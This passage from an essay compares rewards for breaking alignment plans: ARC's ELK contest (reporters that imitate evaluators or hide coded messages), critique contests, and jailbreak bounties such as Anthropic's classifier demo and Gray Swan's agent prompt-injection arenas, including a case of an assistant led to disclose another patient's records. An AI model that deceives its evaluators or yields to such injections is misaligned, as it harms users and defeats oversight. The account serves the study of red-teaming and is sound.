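Many entrants had anticipated the problem and included repairs. One repair was to remove the reporter's freedom in phrasing its answers, either by stripping out variations in wording or by allowing only a few possible answers. Another was to check the answers for consistency, so that the reporter could not make up each one independently. If it claimed that a robber had entered through the roof, its answers about the roof alarm would have to be consistent with that claim.

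The repaired version was harder to break because the reporter now has to encode its message in its choice of a complete and consistent story. ARC's simplest example is a question about what is happening on the far side of the moon. The reporter can give any answer, because it has no bearing on the others. A builder can exclude obviously irrelevant questions, but some freedom remains wherever tampering is possible, because the footage does not settle what really happened. Even the answer to whether anyone has tampered with the camera can become part of the code, and that is the question developers most need answered honestly.

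ARC admitted that finding and using such a code might be too hard for a real reporter. The counterexample works only if the reporter can do both, which ARC regarded as a substantial extra assumption. ARC therefore gave main prizes to proposals that survived every counterexample before this one, even though it believed it had broken them. Whether a proposal earned $1,000 or at least $5,000 depended on how much ARC had to assume to break it.

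An entrant in this family kept working on the problem after the contest. He suggested training several AIs separately and making them exchange their notes. He argued that the AIs should use ordinary language in the same way but develop different private codes, so a message hidden in one AI's notes would be nonsense to another. He then gave a counterexample to his own repair, answered it, and ended with the heading "Counterexample: ?" and an invitation for readers to supply another. ARC had finished judging by then, and there was no prize for finding one.

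The results also list Marks, who won the $20,000, for a different idea. It uses a hypothetical series of robberies in which a thief takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't catch the movement. The direct translator reports nearly the same events in the ninth and tenth robberies, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine and then changes its answer in the tenth. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has changed only slightly.

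A slight change is hard to define. Developers can measure how far the predictor's internal state has moved, but a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change sharply too. ARC reported that it had tried and failed to find a better measure of continuity.

### Who earned the credit

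The money thus went to builders. ARC's announced criterion for a main prize was that a proposal had solved all the counterexamples listed so far, and the results name people alongside the strategies they proposed. ARC presents the counterexamples mostly in its own voice, and mentions that several submissions contained new ones without saying whose they were. The rules allowed extra money for a counterexample, so some of the winners may well have received it, but the results don't show who found which one, which would be the main thing to report in cryptography.

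ARC had a sensible reason to pay this way. It could already break every strategy it had thought of, so it had plenty of counterexamples and few strategies that resisted them. Breaking a proposal was also comparatively easy, because under a worst-case standard the breaker chooses the world in which the proposal is tested. An ELK proposal might be broken in an afternoon, and when nearly every proposal fails, another failure is no surprise. By contrast, Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE was news because the underlying protocol had survived 11 years of attempts to break it.

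ARC also wanted to find and train researchers. It described the contest as a way for people to understand its method well enough to start contributing, and one of its staff suggested that anyone with a technical background who produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours might be a good fit for alignment research. Hilton, who won in the first round, is now ARC's vice-president of research. The prize may have had little to do with that, but a contest that also tests potential colleagues offers entrants a chance to work with the organizer, which a bounty from a stranger does not. ARC did not post all the submissions, but it encouraged entrants to post their own.

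ARC was the sponsor, the main breaker and the only judge. It had no obvious motive to cheat, since it badly wanted someone to solve the problem, but an entrant who thought one of ARC's counterexamples was mistaken could appeal only to ARC. The organisers acknowledged that they had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and no doubt some mistakes, which they did not plan to correct because they lacked time. They also warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. This is a reasonable way to run a two-month contest with 197 entries, but it leaves the losing entries unresolved, because a rejection might mean that ARC had a decisive counterexample or that a judge had misread a vague paragraph.

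### Are worst-case counterexamples realistic?

Many people's first reaction is that no real reporter would encode secrets in claims about the far side of the moon. Real models aren't made of Bayes nets either. If the counterexamples are pure fantasy, the contest rewarded people for defending against imaginary problems, and the breakers deserved no credit for inventing them.

Christiano and colleagues answer that a real predictor will be messier than a Bayes net but will probably do something similar at least some of the time. They see no reason why the mess should make honesty easier to train, and think it would be odd if a strategy worked on complicated predictors but failed on a simple one. They also fear that a strategy suited to today's systems could fail soon after AI becomes better than people at important tasks, with little warning or time to find another. They think the worst case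 may also be easier to work on, because researchers can test ideas on paper in minutes instead of waiting for experiments.

These are good reasons to look for strategies without counterexamples, but weaker reasons to abandon a strategy that has one. When a reader asked how likely the various proposals were to help in practice, Christiano conceded that his method wasn't well equipped to answer. Once he gave up on the worst case, he said, he would turn to messier reasoning that relied much more on experiments. He still expected the theoretical work to suggest possible algorithms and difficulties to consider in that process.

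Abram Demski, who won a prize in the contest, defends a more flexible version of the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He regards it as cooperative, since both players want a plan that works and have divided up the labour of checking it. A counterexample shows only that a plan could fail. Readers of alignment research sometimes conclude that researchers expect AI systems to seize control of their own reward signal, when researchers often mean only that the reward signal can't rule it out.

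Demski also thinks the game doesn't need a worst-case standard. The builder can instead claim that a plan will probably work, and the players can then ask how likely the counterexample is. Suppose the builder's plan assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker points out that they might all land tails. With ten fair coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe, but with a billion coins the builder can ignore it.

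Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected in the comments that the game misleads people. A breaker raises a speculative danger, the builder designs around it, and after several rounds they are working in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space", having dismissed simple approaches that might have worked. His example was an AI rewarded for approaching diamonds, which could learn to care about diamonds or about the reward process. Turner thought the details of training would decide which, and he wanted researchers to study those details, by experiment where possible, before concluding that basic reinforcement learning was hopeless.

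Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument, and can answer a counterexample by running the experiment. Turner agreed that his complaint was about how people usually play the game, not the game itself. They still disagreed about evidence. Demski doubted that tests on current systems would reveal much about far more capable ones, and compared relying on them to guessing the landscape beyond the next hill from measurements on this side.

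The contest followed the strict version, so its results are weak evidence of which winning ideas would work on a real model. But ARC paid more when a counterexample needed an additional pessimistic assumption, so the prizes partly reflected Demski's concern with plausibility.

### ELK and ARC since the contest

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving ELK or towards understanding clearly why it was hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next turned to a more mathematical open problem, how to reason about quantities by presuming them independent until there is evidence otherwise, which it described as central to its approach to ELK. By December 2025, ELK was no longer ARC's main focus. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, reports that ARC had spent the past year on a framework called the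 matching sampling principle. The visitor had found ELK sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on existing models.

The principle concerns ways of estimating how a neural network behaves. The usual way is sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. Sampling can miss a rare disaster, or a model that behaves well only during testing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that for any type of network, there is a method that works from the network's internal structure and does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that ARC has such a method for one simple type, the multilayer perceptron. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is low enough.

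Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons, is more closely related to the diamond problem. That part of the programme is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined conjecture. Several contest entrants had proposed recognising a human simulator by its resemblance to other models of human behaviour. ARC's counterexample was that training might produce a scrambled simulator that resembled none of them. In its newer work, ARC accepts that such scrambling could defeat any analysis of a finished network in the worst case, so it plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

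In August 2026, Christiano announced that he was returning to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he gives the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's own researchers obsolete, and says that if it fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC has also started another contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with the company AIcrowd. Like the eliciting-latent-knowledge contest, it rewards people for building something, in this case improvements on ARC's estimation methods for random multilayer perceptrons. Estimates can be scored against the network's measured behaviour, so this contest should need far fewer judgment calls.

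*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the original ELK counterexample into a theorem. Suppose that developers reward a model for answers that an evaluator accepts, and that the evaluator is always right during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. An honest model and a model that imitates the evaluator then perform equally well in training, so a training strategy that does not favor either one may produce the imitator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that does as well as possible in all situations is an imitator.

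ARC had told entrants in 2022 that it suspected better data would never be enough, and that a solution would have to use the model's internals. The theorem supports that suspicion, but it doesn't refute the main prize-winning strategies, because most of them tried to make training favor the direct translator. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers represent the world with the same variables. That assumption excludes ontology mismatch, on which ARC had based all its counterexamples.

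An idea for which ARC found a counterexample in the contest has reappeared as a practical method. Some entrants had proposed training a model on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, labelled by how careful each evaluator was, and then asking for the judgement of an evaluator better than any in the data. ARC objected that the model might learn only how labels and judgements were related in its data, and would behave badly when given a label it could never have seen. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a very similar approach with language models. It varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model which level applies, in the hope that the model will behave in deployment as if an ideal evaluator were watching. ARC's counterexample shows only that this could fail on a real model, so an experiment would have to test how the model behaves at a level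 of oversight higher than any it was trained on.

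## Posts and contests that criticise alignment plans

Few critics of alignment plans have had a contest to enter. Most write critique posts, which are public essays against a named plan, usually on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Critics choose the plan and the standard for judging it, and they publish without prior approval. The plan's authors can reply in the comments. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, for example, argues that the AI assistants OpenAI intends to build for alignment research would probably help at least as much with building more powerful AI, since aligned systems are likely to be harder to build than unaligned ones.

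Critics usually write these posts for nothing, though several organisers have tried to attract more criticism with prizes.

### Soares's survey of alignment plans

In a 2022 post, Nate Soares, lead author of the 2015 paper on shutdown buttons, reviewed about a dozen approaches to alignment and argued that nearly all of them avoid the hardest part of the problem. In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that he considers the technical question of how to aim an advanced AI at any goal to be harder than the moral question of which goal to choose. He expects that at some point an AI's capabilities will start to work far outside its training but its alignment won't carry over, which he calls the sharp left turn. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but humans invented birth control once they were clever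 enough.

Soares therefore asks whether each plan, if it succeeded, would keep an AI directed at a chosen target through this change. The target needn't be a good one. He would consider it an enormous advance if someone worked out how to build an AI that reliably kept turning as much of the universe as possible into diamonds.

One plan Soares considers is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are planning to deceive anyone. He objects that truthfulness is a harder target than diamonds. Diamond is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, while truthfulness depends on what people believe and what counts as misleading them. If nobody knows how to keep an AI aimed at diamonds, a proposal to aim it at truth assumes someone has already solved the problem. The main author of the alignment appendix to a paper on truthful AI replied that it had never offered truthfulness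 as a plan for the central problems. The appendix had warned that work on truthfulness would run into many of the same difficulties.

Soares also applies his test to eliciting latent knowledge. In his version of the plan, developers train a reporter alongside the AI, use it to notice when the AI starts to contemplate deception, and then train the deception away. He objects that the AI might gain most of its new abilities from something other than training, much as people owe modern technology to culture and textbooks rather than to their genes. More training might then fail to correct it in time. The AI's concepts might also change so much that the reporter could no longer translate them. Soares compares this to learning to decode the visual cortex of mammals and then having to interpret an animal that has begun to think about topology. If the reporter keeps up, it must be very capable itself,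 and developers have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

ARC's researchers disputed both the description and the objections. One explained that ARC doesn't plan to rely on asking an AI whether it is being deceptive, because the AI might not know, and that ELK wasn't meant to deal with the sharp left turn. Christiano thought Soares was saying only that ARC might fail to solve ELK, or that a reporter would also have to follow whatever the AI learned outside training. He found this too vague to help him, though he acknowledged that Soares could reasonably say the same of ARC's hopes. He would have been more persuaded if Soares had started from a range of plausible approaches, shown how each fails, and then presented the sharp left turn as what the failures had in common.

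Soares broke neither plan in the sense that a cipher is broken. The people who had worked on the plans denied making the claims he attacked, and he couldn't demonstrate a failure that depends on how future AI systems behave. But their replies support his main point, that hardly anyone was working on this problem. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the survey, also agreed that the plans he considers don't engage much with such a scenario, and explained that he thinks it unlikely. The researchers agreed a fair amount about what the plans leave out, but very little about whether the omissions matter.

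Soares wrote most of the survey as conversations between himself and imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he might be misrepresenting them. One reader said he would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of paraphrases instead of quotations. John Wentworth, whose work Soares praised, pointed out that his imaginary version was working on something the real Wentworth had only mentioned once in conversation. Soares did include real emails from Stuart Armstrong, who had devised the indifference formula and was now working on how an AI should extend its goals to new situations, but Armstrong still replied that Soares had focused on a minor part of the method.

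LessWrong's moderators included the survey in their recommended posts, and one of them wrote that without posts like it, people could waste a lot of time on research agendas with nothing prompting them to reconsider. But the prize money went to Quintin Pope for attacking the survey's central premise. His essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* won one of the $50,000 first prizes in the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. In a comment on the survey, a reader had already objected to the analogy with evolution. Evolution shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding, but it didn't train their values directly, so the way a person's upbringing shapes their values may be a better guide to what training does to an AI.

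That contest invited challenges to the funder's own views, which leaned towards worry about AI, so it mostly rewarded criticism of arguments that AI is dangerous. One of the $37,500 second prizes went to an essay arguing that deceptive alignment (an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals) is less than 1% likely by default. When a reader asked what the winners had changed, an organiser at Open Philanthropy replied that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton".

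### The Critique-a-Thons

Kabir Kumar's website AI-Plans.com collects alignment plans and criticisms of them. In August 2023, when it held over 100 plans, Kumar and his team ran a ten-day "Critique-a-Thon". They seem to have considered a $300 prize fund at first, but they asked for $500 and later reported receiving it. They had announced prizes of $200, $125 and $75, with two honourable mentions of $50 each.

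The roughly 20 participants began by listing ways an alignment plan can go wrong. Each then picked a few plans, marked up to five of the listed weaknesses that might apply, and gave a percentage for their confidence in each. They spent the next four days arguing in pairs, with one person defending the weakness as real and the other questioning it, and swapped sides along the way. This is a sensible way to improve a critique, because people who have to argue against their own objection are likely to find its weak points before a judge does.

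The organisers judged critiques on accuracy, precision, communication, evidence and novelty. A critique counted as accurate if it described the plan correctly, even if it was wrong about the plan's flaws. Precision was closer to what a cryptographer would want, because it favoured exact arguments that somebody could assess or refute. But the organisers didn't require anybody to determine whether an argument worked.

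The event produced more than 40 critiques, so the fund came to about $12 per critique. Kumar had planned on one week of judging, but later appealed publicly for help judging the final 11. A postdoctoral researcher at MIT, a facilitator of a course on AI governance and some independent researchers had already helped. Critics were evidently easier to find than judges. When somebody suggested larger prizes before the event, Kumar answered that more than a dozen people had signed up without any guarantee of a prize, and that at some point it might make more sense to pay the judges.

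In September, the team doubled the fund to $1,000 and asked participants to identify plans' strengths as well as weaknesses. This second event drew over 70 submissions. The team removed the authors' names before judging so that unknown critics could compete with established ones.

For the third event, that December, the organisers offered $800 for the best write-ups and another $200 for the three people who added the most critiques to the site, split into prizes of $100, $60 and $40. Strengths counted as critiques too, and the organisers would exclude only critiques that other users had voted below zero.

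Paying by the number of critiques makes some sense for a website that needs content, but it encourages people to write ten hasty critiques instead of one careful one, or to paste the same general objection under every plan that relies on human feedback. Cryptography has no such prize for attempting the most attacks. The voting rule helps only if people vote, and a participant from an earlier round, while encouraging others to join, wrote that engagement had been very low. A critique that nobody read would have counted as much as one that refuted a plan.

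### The AI Alignment Prize

An older contest offered much more money and still ran out of entrants. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize, with funding from Christiano, to encourage better work on alignment in general. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives these figures for its four rounds:

| Round | Entries | Awards | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
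| Second | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| Third | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

These sums add up to $60,000, although the same page gives a total of $50,000. The number of entries fell even though the average prize money per entry rose from $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last.

In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the contest after the fourth round because participation kept falling. In the comments, one of them called the prize small in money and prestige. He doubted that anyone would do good work just for a chance at $5,000, and thought prestige would be a stronger incentive but was hard to supply "unless you have a stash of it somewhere". He also said that the main resource required was time. Some readers had given up because the winners looked like people who would have done the work anyway. Another reader said that without the prize she would probably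 not have written up her research agenda, or would have done so much later.

The judges could reward criticism, and in the last round they gave Wei Dai $2,500 for two posts, one of them on neglected problems in AI safety. But nobody had set aside money for breaks, and one third-round winner's account shows how a break could go unpaid. He had proposed "whitelisting", in which an AI may make only the kinds of change that people have approved. Abram Demski commented that its most damning flaw seemed to be clinginess, meaning that the AI might also try to stop everyone else from making changes. The winner spent several hours working out a repair and credited Demski with prompting it, but the award was for the proposal and its repair.

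Christiano, meanwhile, offered $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that his own preferred approach to alignment was doomed. The approach, iterated amplification, builds up a capable AI in stages. People work with copies of the current system to answer harder questions, then train the next system on the results. Christiano reasoned that many people favoured this approach or something similar, so it would be very valuable to learn of any fatal flaw while they could still adjust the plan or abandon it. Of the contests here, this one most resembles a bounty for breaking a cipher, since it had a named target and the target's designer put up the money. But Christiano asked for evidence that a broad research programme would fail, which is much harder to judge than a recovered key.

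### The effective altruism criticism contest

Effective altruism is a movement that aims to work out how to do the most good, and to do it. Many of its members work on AI safety. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) announced a contest for criticism of the movement's ideas and organisations. They argued that good criticism is scarce because it is often thankless, especially when it is narrow and unlikely to attract attention. An entrant could win by checking someone's argument and reporting that it held up.

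The contest drew 341 submissions, and the judges awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. Two entries by one author shared $25,000, two others won $20,000 each, seven won $5,000 each and 20 won $1,000 each. The organisers were also prepared to pay $100,000 for a critique likely to change the movement's course, but no entry received it.

None of the 30 public winners attacks an alignment proposal. The nearest is probably Jennifer Lin's $20,000 review of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, which estimates when AI might transform the world by comparing computers with brains and with evolution. Lin questioned whether 2022 methods would scale that far, and whether anyone could specify a set of designs to search through in the way evolution did. But this is criticism of a forecast, and an alignment plan could be sound or hopeless whatever the date. (The remaining winner is private, because its author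 sent it straight to the organisation concerned.)

The winning entry that most resembles a cipher break was about charity, not AI. It earned $1,000 for arguing that GiveWell, an organisation that estimates how much good charities do per dollar, hadn't allowed enough for the benefits of deworming programmes fading over time. GiveWell agreed that allowing for more decay would lower its estimate, and said that making the change earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. GiveWell didn't accept every detail of the new calculation, but it could state the effect in dollars because it had published a model with a number for critics to dispute, which few alignment plans have.

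Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* asked what the contest's rules revealed about the criticism the organisers wanted to hear. It won $1,000, although many of the judges disagreed with it. Another entry warned that the movement's dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX backed the contest's prize money, gave people a motive not to look at him too closely. It won nothing, though one judge later listed it among the entries worth highlighting. FTX collapsed within two months of the results. The entry hadn't predicted this, as it was about conflicts of interest rather than fraud, but the collapse made its subject look far more important than the judges' decision had.

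### Judging without a test

Judges of critique contests have no check comparable to the published hashes in Microsoft's SIKE challenge. Vaintrob and colleagues told their judges to consider how much an entry had changed their minds about something important, and listed qualities such as novelty, focus and openness about evidence. These criteria are reasonable, but a wrong argument can meet all of them. The organisers said that a prize didn't mean they thought a critique was entirely correct.

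The difficulty remains even with expert judges if the experts disagree. A commenter in *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, discussing a huge prize for solving alignment, recalls that Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky could never agree on whether iterated amplification was promising. Some people had suggested that both men should have to approve the winner. The same rule for critiques would guard against undeserved prizes but award few, because a critic would have to convince the person who still believed in the plan. If only one of them judged, the critic's chances would depend heavily on which one.

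Judging is also slow work. The panel for the effective altruism contest cast nearly 800 votes, a little over two per submission, and two judges supplied more than a quarter of the scores. A judge who read 170 entries reports in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that the contest yielded dozens of new points, but that most people made the same points, some of which dated back to 2011. He thought the movement might have ignored its critics, the critics might not have read each other, or there might be few objections to find. He and others planned a public tracker of valid criticisms to help determine which explanation was right.

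### Reviews and journals

Academic journals have a regular supply of peer reviewers to judge work. The people who built the Alignment Forum considered that model. They thought they might have invested in a journal or conference twenty years earlier, but decided that an online forum could review work faster and more thoroughly.

By the winter of 2022–23 one of them was less satisfied. Many researchers had told him they wanted more review, so he invited them to write about alignment posts from 2021 in LessWrong's annual review, in which users reassess posts that are at least a year old. Users had nominated 88 of these alignment posts. He hesitated to set up anything more official because researchers in such a young field didn't yet share standards of quality.

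Shah, whom he had named as someone who wanted more review, had doubts. He expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, whereas he usually found discussion of the details useful. Commenters on the two forums didn't seem to him very good at engaging with details, and he thought most didn't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. He also thought that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to catch the authors' mistakes. Another reader replied that reviewers only needed to make different mistakes. Shah accepted this but still didn't expect them to catch much.

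Someone else suggested splitting each review into one part on the work's importance and one on its methods, so that a reviewer who doubted the whole approach could still check the details. Shah replied that academic reviewers already concentrate on the details once they are satisfied that a problem is worth studying. People in alignment haven't agreed on which problems are worth studying.

Shah was already reviewing papers in detail, but mostly in private. He guessed that making this feedback public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for strangers with different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. If he found a serious flaw in a draft, the author could fix it and nobody else would hear of it. Private feedback improves the paper, but the reviewer gets no publication or citation, and the next person with the same idea has to find the flaw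 again.

Another participant wanted a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return the first reviews within two weeks. He also wanted to use prediction markets to forecast a paper's impact, and to give more weight to reviewers who forecast well. An opponent feared that a journal would divide people's attention and preferred to pay for reviews on the existing forums. A third participant had heard several such proposals and said none had happened, mostly because everyone was busy.

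In March 2026, the post *An Alignment Journal* announced a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research and invited people to join as authors, reviewers and editors. The organisers plan to pay reviewers, attribute the reviews, and have reviewers write an abstract summarising their assessment. A later post on the journal's policies, also called *An Alignment Journal*, says that feedback on forums is very uneven, and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. Experts also generally get no reward for reviewing on forums, because universities regard it as informal.

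The scheme would give reviewers payment and attribution, which they mostly lack now, and an abstract written by a reviewer could warn readers about a weakness in the paper itself. It would do less for someone who finds a fatal flaw, because if the editors reject the paper as a result, presumably no abstract will be published to explain why. If a plan is never submitted, a critic would have to write a separate paper about its flaw, and the editors would have to consider a refutation worth publishing.

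## Bounties and competitions for jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are the breaks in alignment that most resemble breaking a cipher, because a judge mostly has to check whether a model answered a question it should have refused. Judging a critique requires working out whether an argument is right. For a jailbreak competition, an organiser can name a model, keep its safeguards unchanged while people attack them, and list the requests that the model must refuse. An attacker soon finds out whether an attempt has worked. The organiser can also announce the reward before anyone starts, as Microsoft did for its toy versions of SIKE.

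The test is still less exact than checking a secret key, partly because the same input can produce different answers. One OpenAI bounty therefore accepts a report of a hijacked AI agent only if the behaviour occurs at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has invited outsiders to attack its constitutional classifiers. These are separate AI systems that check users' messages and the model's replies, and block harmful material. Anthropic writes principles about what to allow (recipes for mustard, but not for mustard gas), has Claude generate many examples of allowed and disallowed content, and trains the classifiers on them.

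According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company first tested a prototype through a private bounty. It gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic might never have been able to use it.

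Anthropic then put an improved version online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and let anyone attack it. This time entrants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days, but Anthropic judged that only one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's jailbreak borderline, partly because the technique needed considerable changes for some questions.

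Anthropic didn't offer prizes until the third day of the demo, when it promised $10,000 to the first entrant to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Two different entrants won these prizes. Anthropic also rewarded the other two, although they hadn't qualified for a prize, and paid out $55,000 in all. Most participants earned nothing, and the average was about $15 for each hour spent on the challenge, far below the $125 an hour that Ajeya Cotra had estimated for someone like herself entering the eliciting-latent-knowledge contest.

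An automated grader, a copy of Claude, decided whether an answer was detailed enough to pass a level by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. The grading instructions in the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), set a minimum number of topics that an answer must cover, but also require the grader to consider whether an incomplete answer makes significant progress.

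The demo's grader made some mistakes, such as refusing to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that a better grading procedure would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It also regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth, and still counted only four finishers. An error rate of 0.26% is far lower than the rate at which judges of critique contests disagree.

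The demo was also easier to beat than a deployed product would be. Entrants learned at once from the grader whether they had succeeded, whereas a criminal would have to try out the model's instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. In normal use it could update them after a successful attack and investigate people who kept triggering them.

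### Competitions on agents and an open model

Gray Swan, a security start-up in Pittsburgh, runs a website called the Arena, where people compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. When it opened in September 2024, most of the targets were chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that contestants broke models from every company. They broke some open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day.

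In 2025 Gray Swan ran a challenge to attack AI agents, which can use tools and take actions as well as write answers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the targets as assistants in realistic settings. In one example, a participant got an assistant to look up and disclose another patient's medical records. Success is easier to define for an agent than for a chatbot, because the organiser can check whether the agent took a forbidden action. Gray Swan ranked contestants on a live leaderboard and added their successful attacks to benchmarks to test later models.

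Gray Swan has since run such contests regularly. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, all on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Gray Swan built this series with the UK government's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, and several of the companies whose models were targets. In October 2026 it opened its largest competition so far, with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up the money, according to Kahn.

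OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming challenge had a more permanent target, although it was less like breaking a cipher. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI released the model gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. It opened the contest at the same time on Kaggle, a data science competition site. Anyone can download the model and run it on an ordinary laptop with enough memory, so anyone who doubts a result can repeat the attack on exactly the same model years later. That is impossible once a company changes or retires a model that runs only on its own servers.

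But OpenAI's entrants had to find harmful behaviour that nobody had reported before, without a list of forbidden questions, so the judges had to consider how new and how serious each finding was. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) offered ten prizes of $50,000. Teams could submit up to five issues, and the rules in a listing for the challenge required a reproducible report on each one and an account of the team's strategy, tools and lessons learned. The judges included people from OpenAI, its rival Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Entrants therefore didn't depend entirely on the company whose model they were attacking, unlike entrants in Anthropic's demo.

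The contest attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). With ten winners, a team had roughly a 1 in 60 chance of a prize, and prize money averaged about $830 per competing team. A winner received as much as Castryck and Decru did for solving Microsoft's larger toy instance of SIKE, and more than anyone won in the eliciting-latent-knowledge contest.

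### What companies pay in late 2026

The largest payments for jailbreaks have risen quickly. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, then up to $25,000 for one that beat an updated version of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By March 2026 the limit was $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants in this programme try to get answers to a private set of questions about biological threats. Anthropic gives them free access to a copy of its latest model with the current classifiers. It pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, but sets the amount at its sole discretion.

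OpenAI's bounties follow a similar design. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 again in April 2026, this time for answers to five questions. Three months later, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent and private, but didn't report whether anyone had won the earlier rounds. Anthropic's programme page also gives no results. The companies may be paying more because universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or because a jailbreak could do more damage with a more capable model. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many people have claimed the money.

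Most AI companies' other bounties exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, and covers hijacked agents and leaks of confidential information. Help Net Security reports that it excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI refers researchers to occasional private campaigns. Google's bounty for AI products has a top base reward of $20,000, which can rise to $30,000 for a particularly good report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that this bounty excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues". Google encourages people to report these problems anyway, but thinks a reward programme is the wrong way to deal with them.

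In November 2026 OpenAI raised its highest payment for software flaws to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times its reward for a universal jailbreak, but it applies only to exceptional findings. The usual limit for a critical flaw in a core product is $30,000 before bonuses, which is less than the jailbreak reward. A skilled attacker might reasonably choose to look for either, so universal jailbreaks are no longer obviously underpaid.

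### Names, papers and jobs

Money is the easiest of the five kinds of credit to find in these programmes. Whether researchers can publish their findings depends on which programme they enter. Anyone who joins Anthropic's continuing bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Anthropic's summary on the programme's page, participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They also may not discuss the questions, the classifiers, the models or the other participants. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

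Under such terms, Castryck and Decru could have told people that they were taking part in a SIKE bounty, but they could not have published the attack without permission. Read literally, the terms would have barred them from even mentioning that it worked. Without publication, the conference would have had no paper to reward, NIST would have had nothing to cite, and Giacomo Pope would have had no code to rewrite. OpenAI's biological bounty also requires a non-disclosure agreement.

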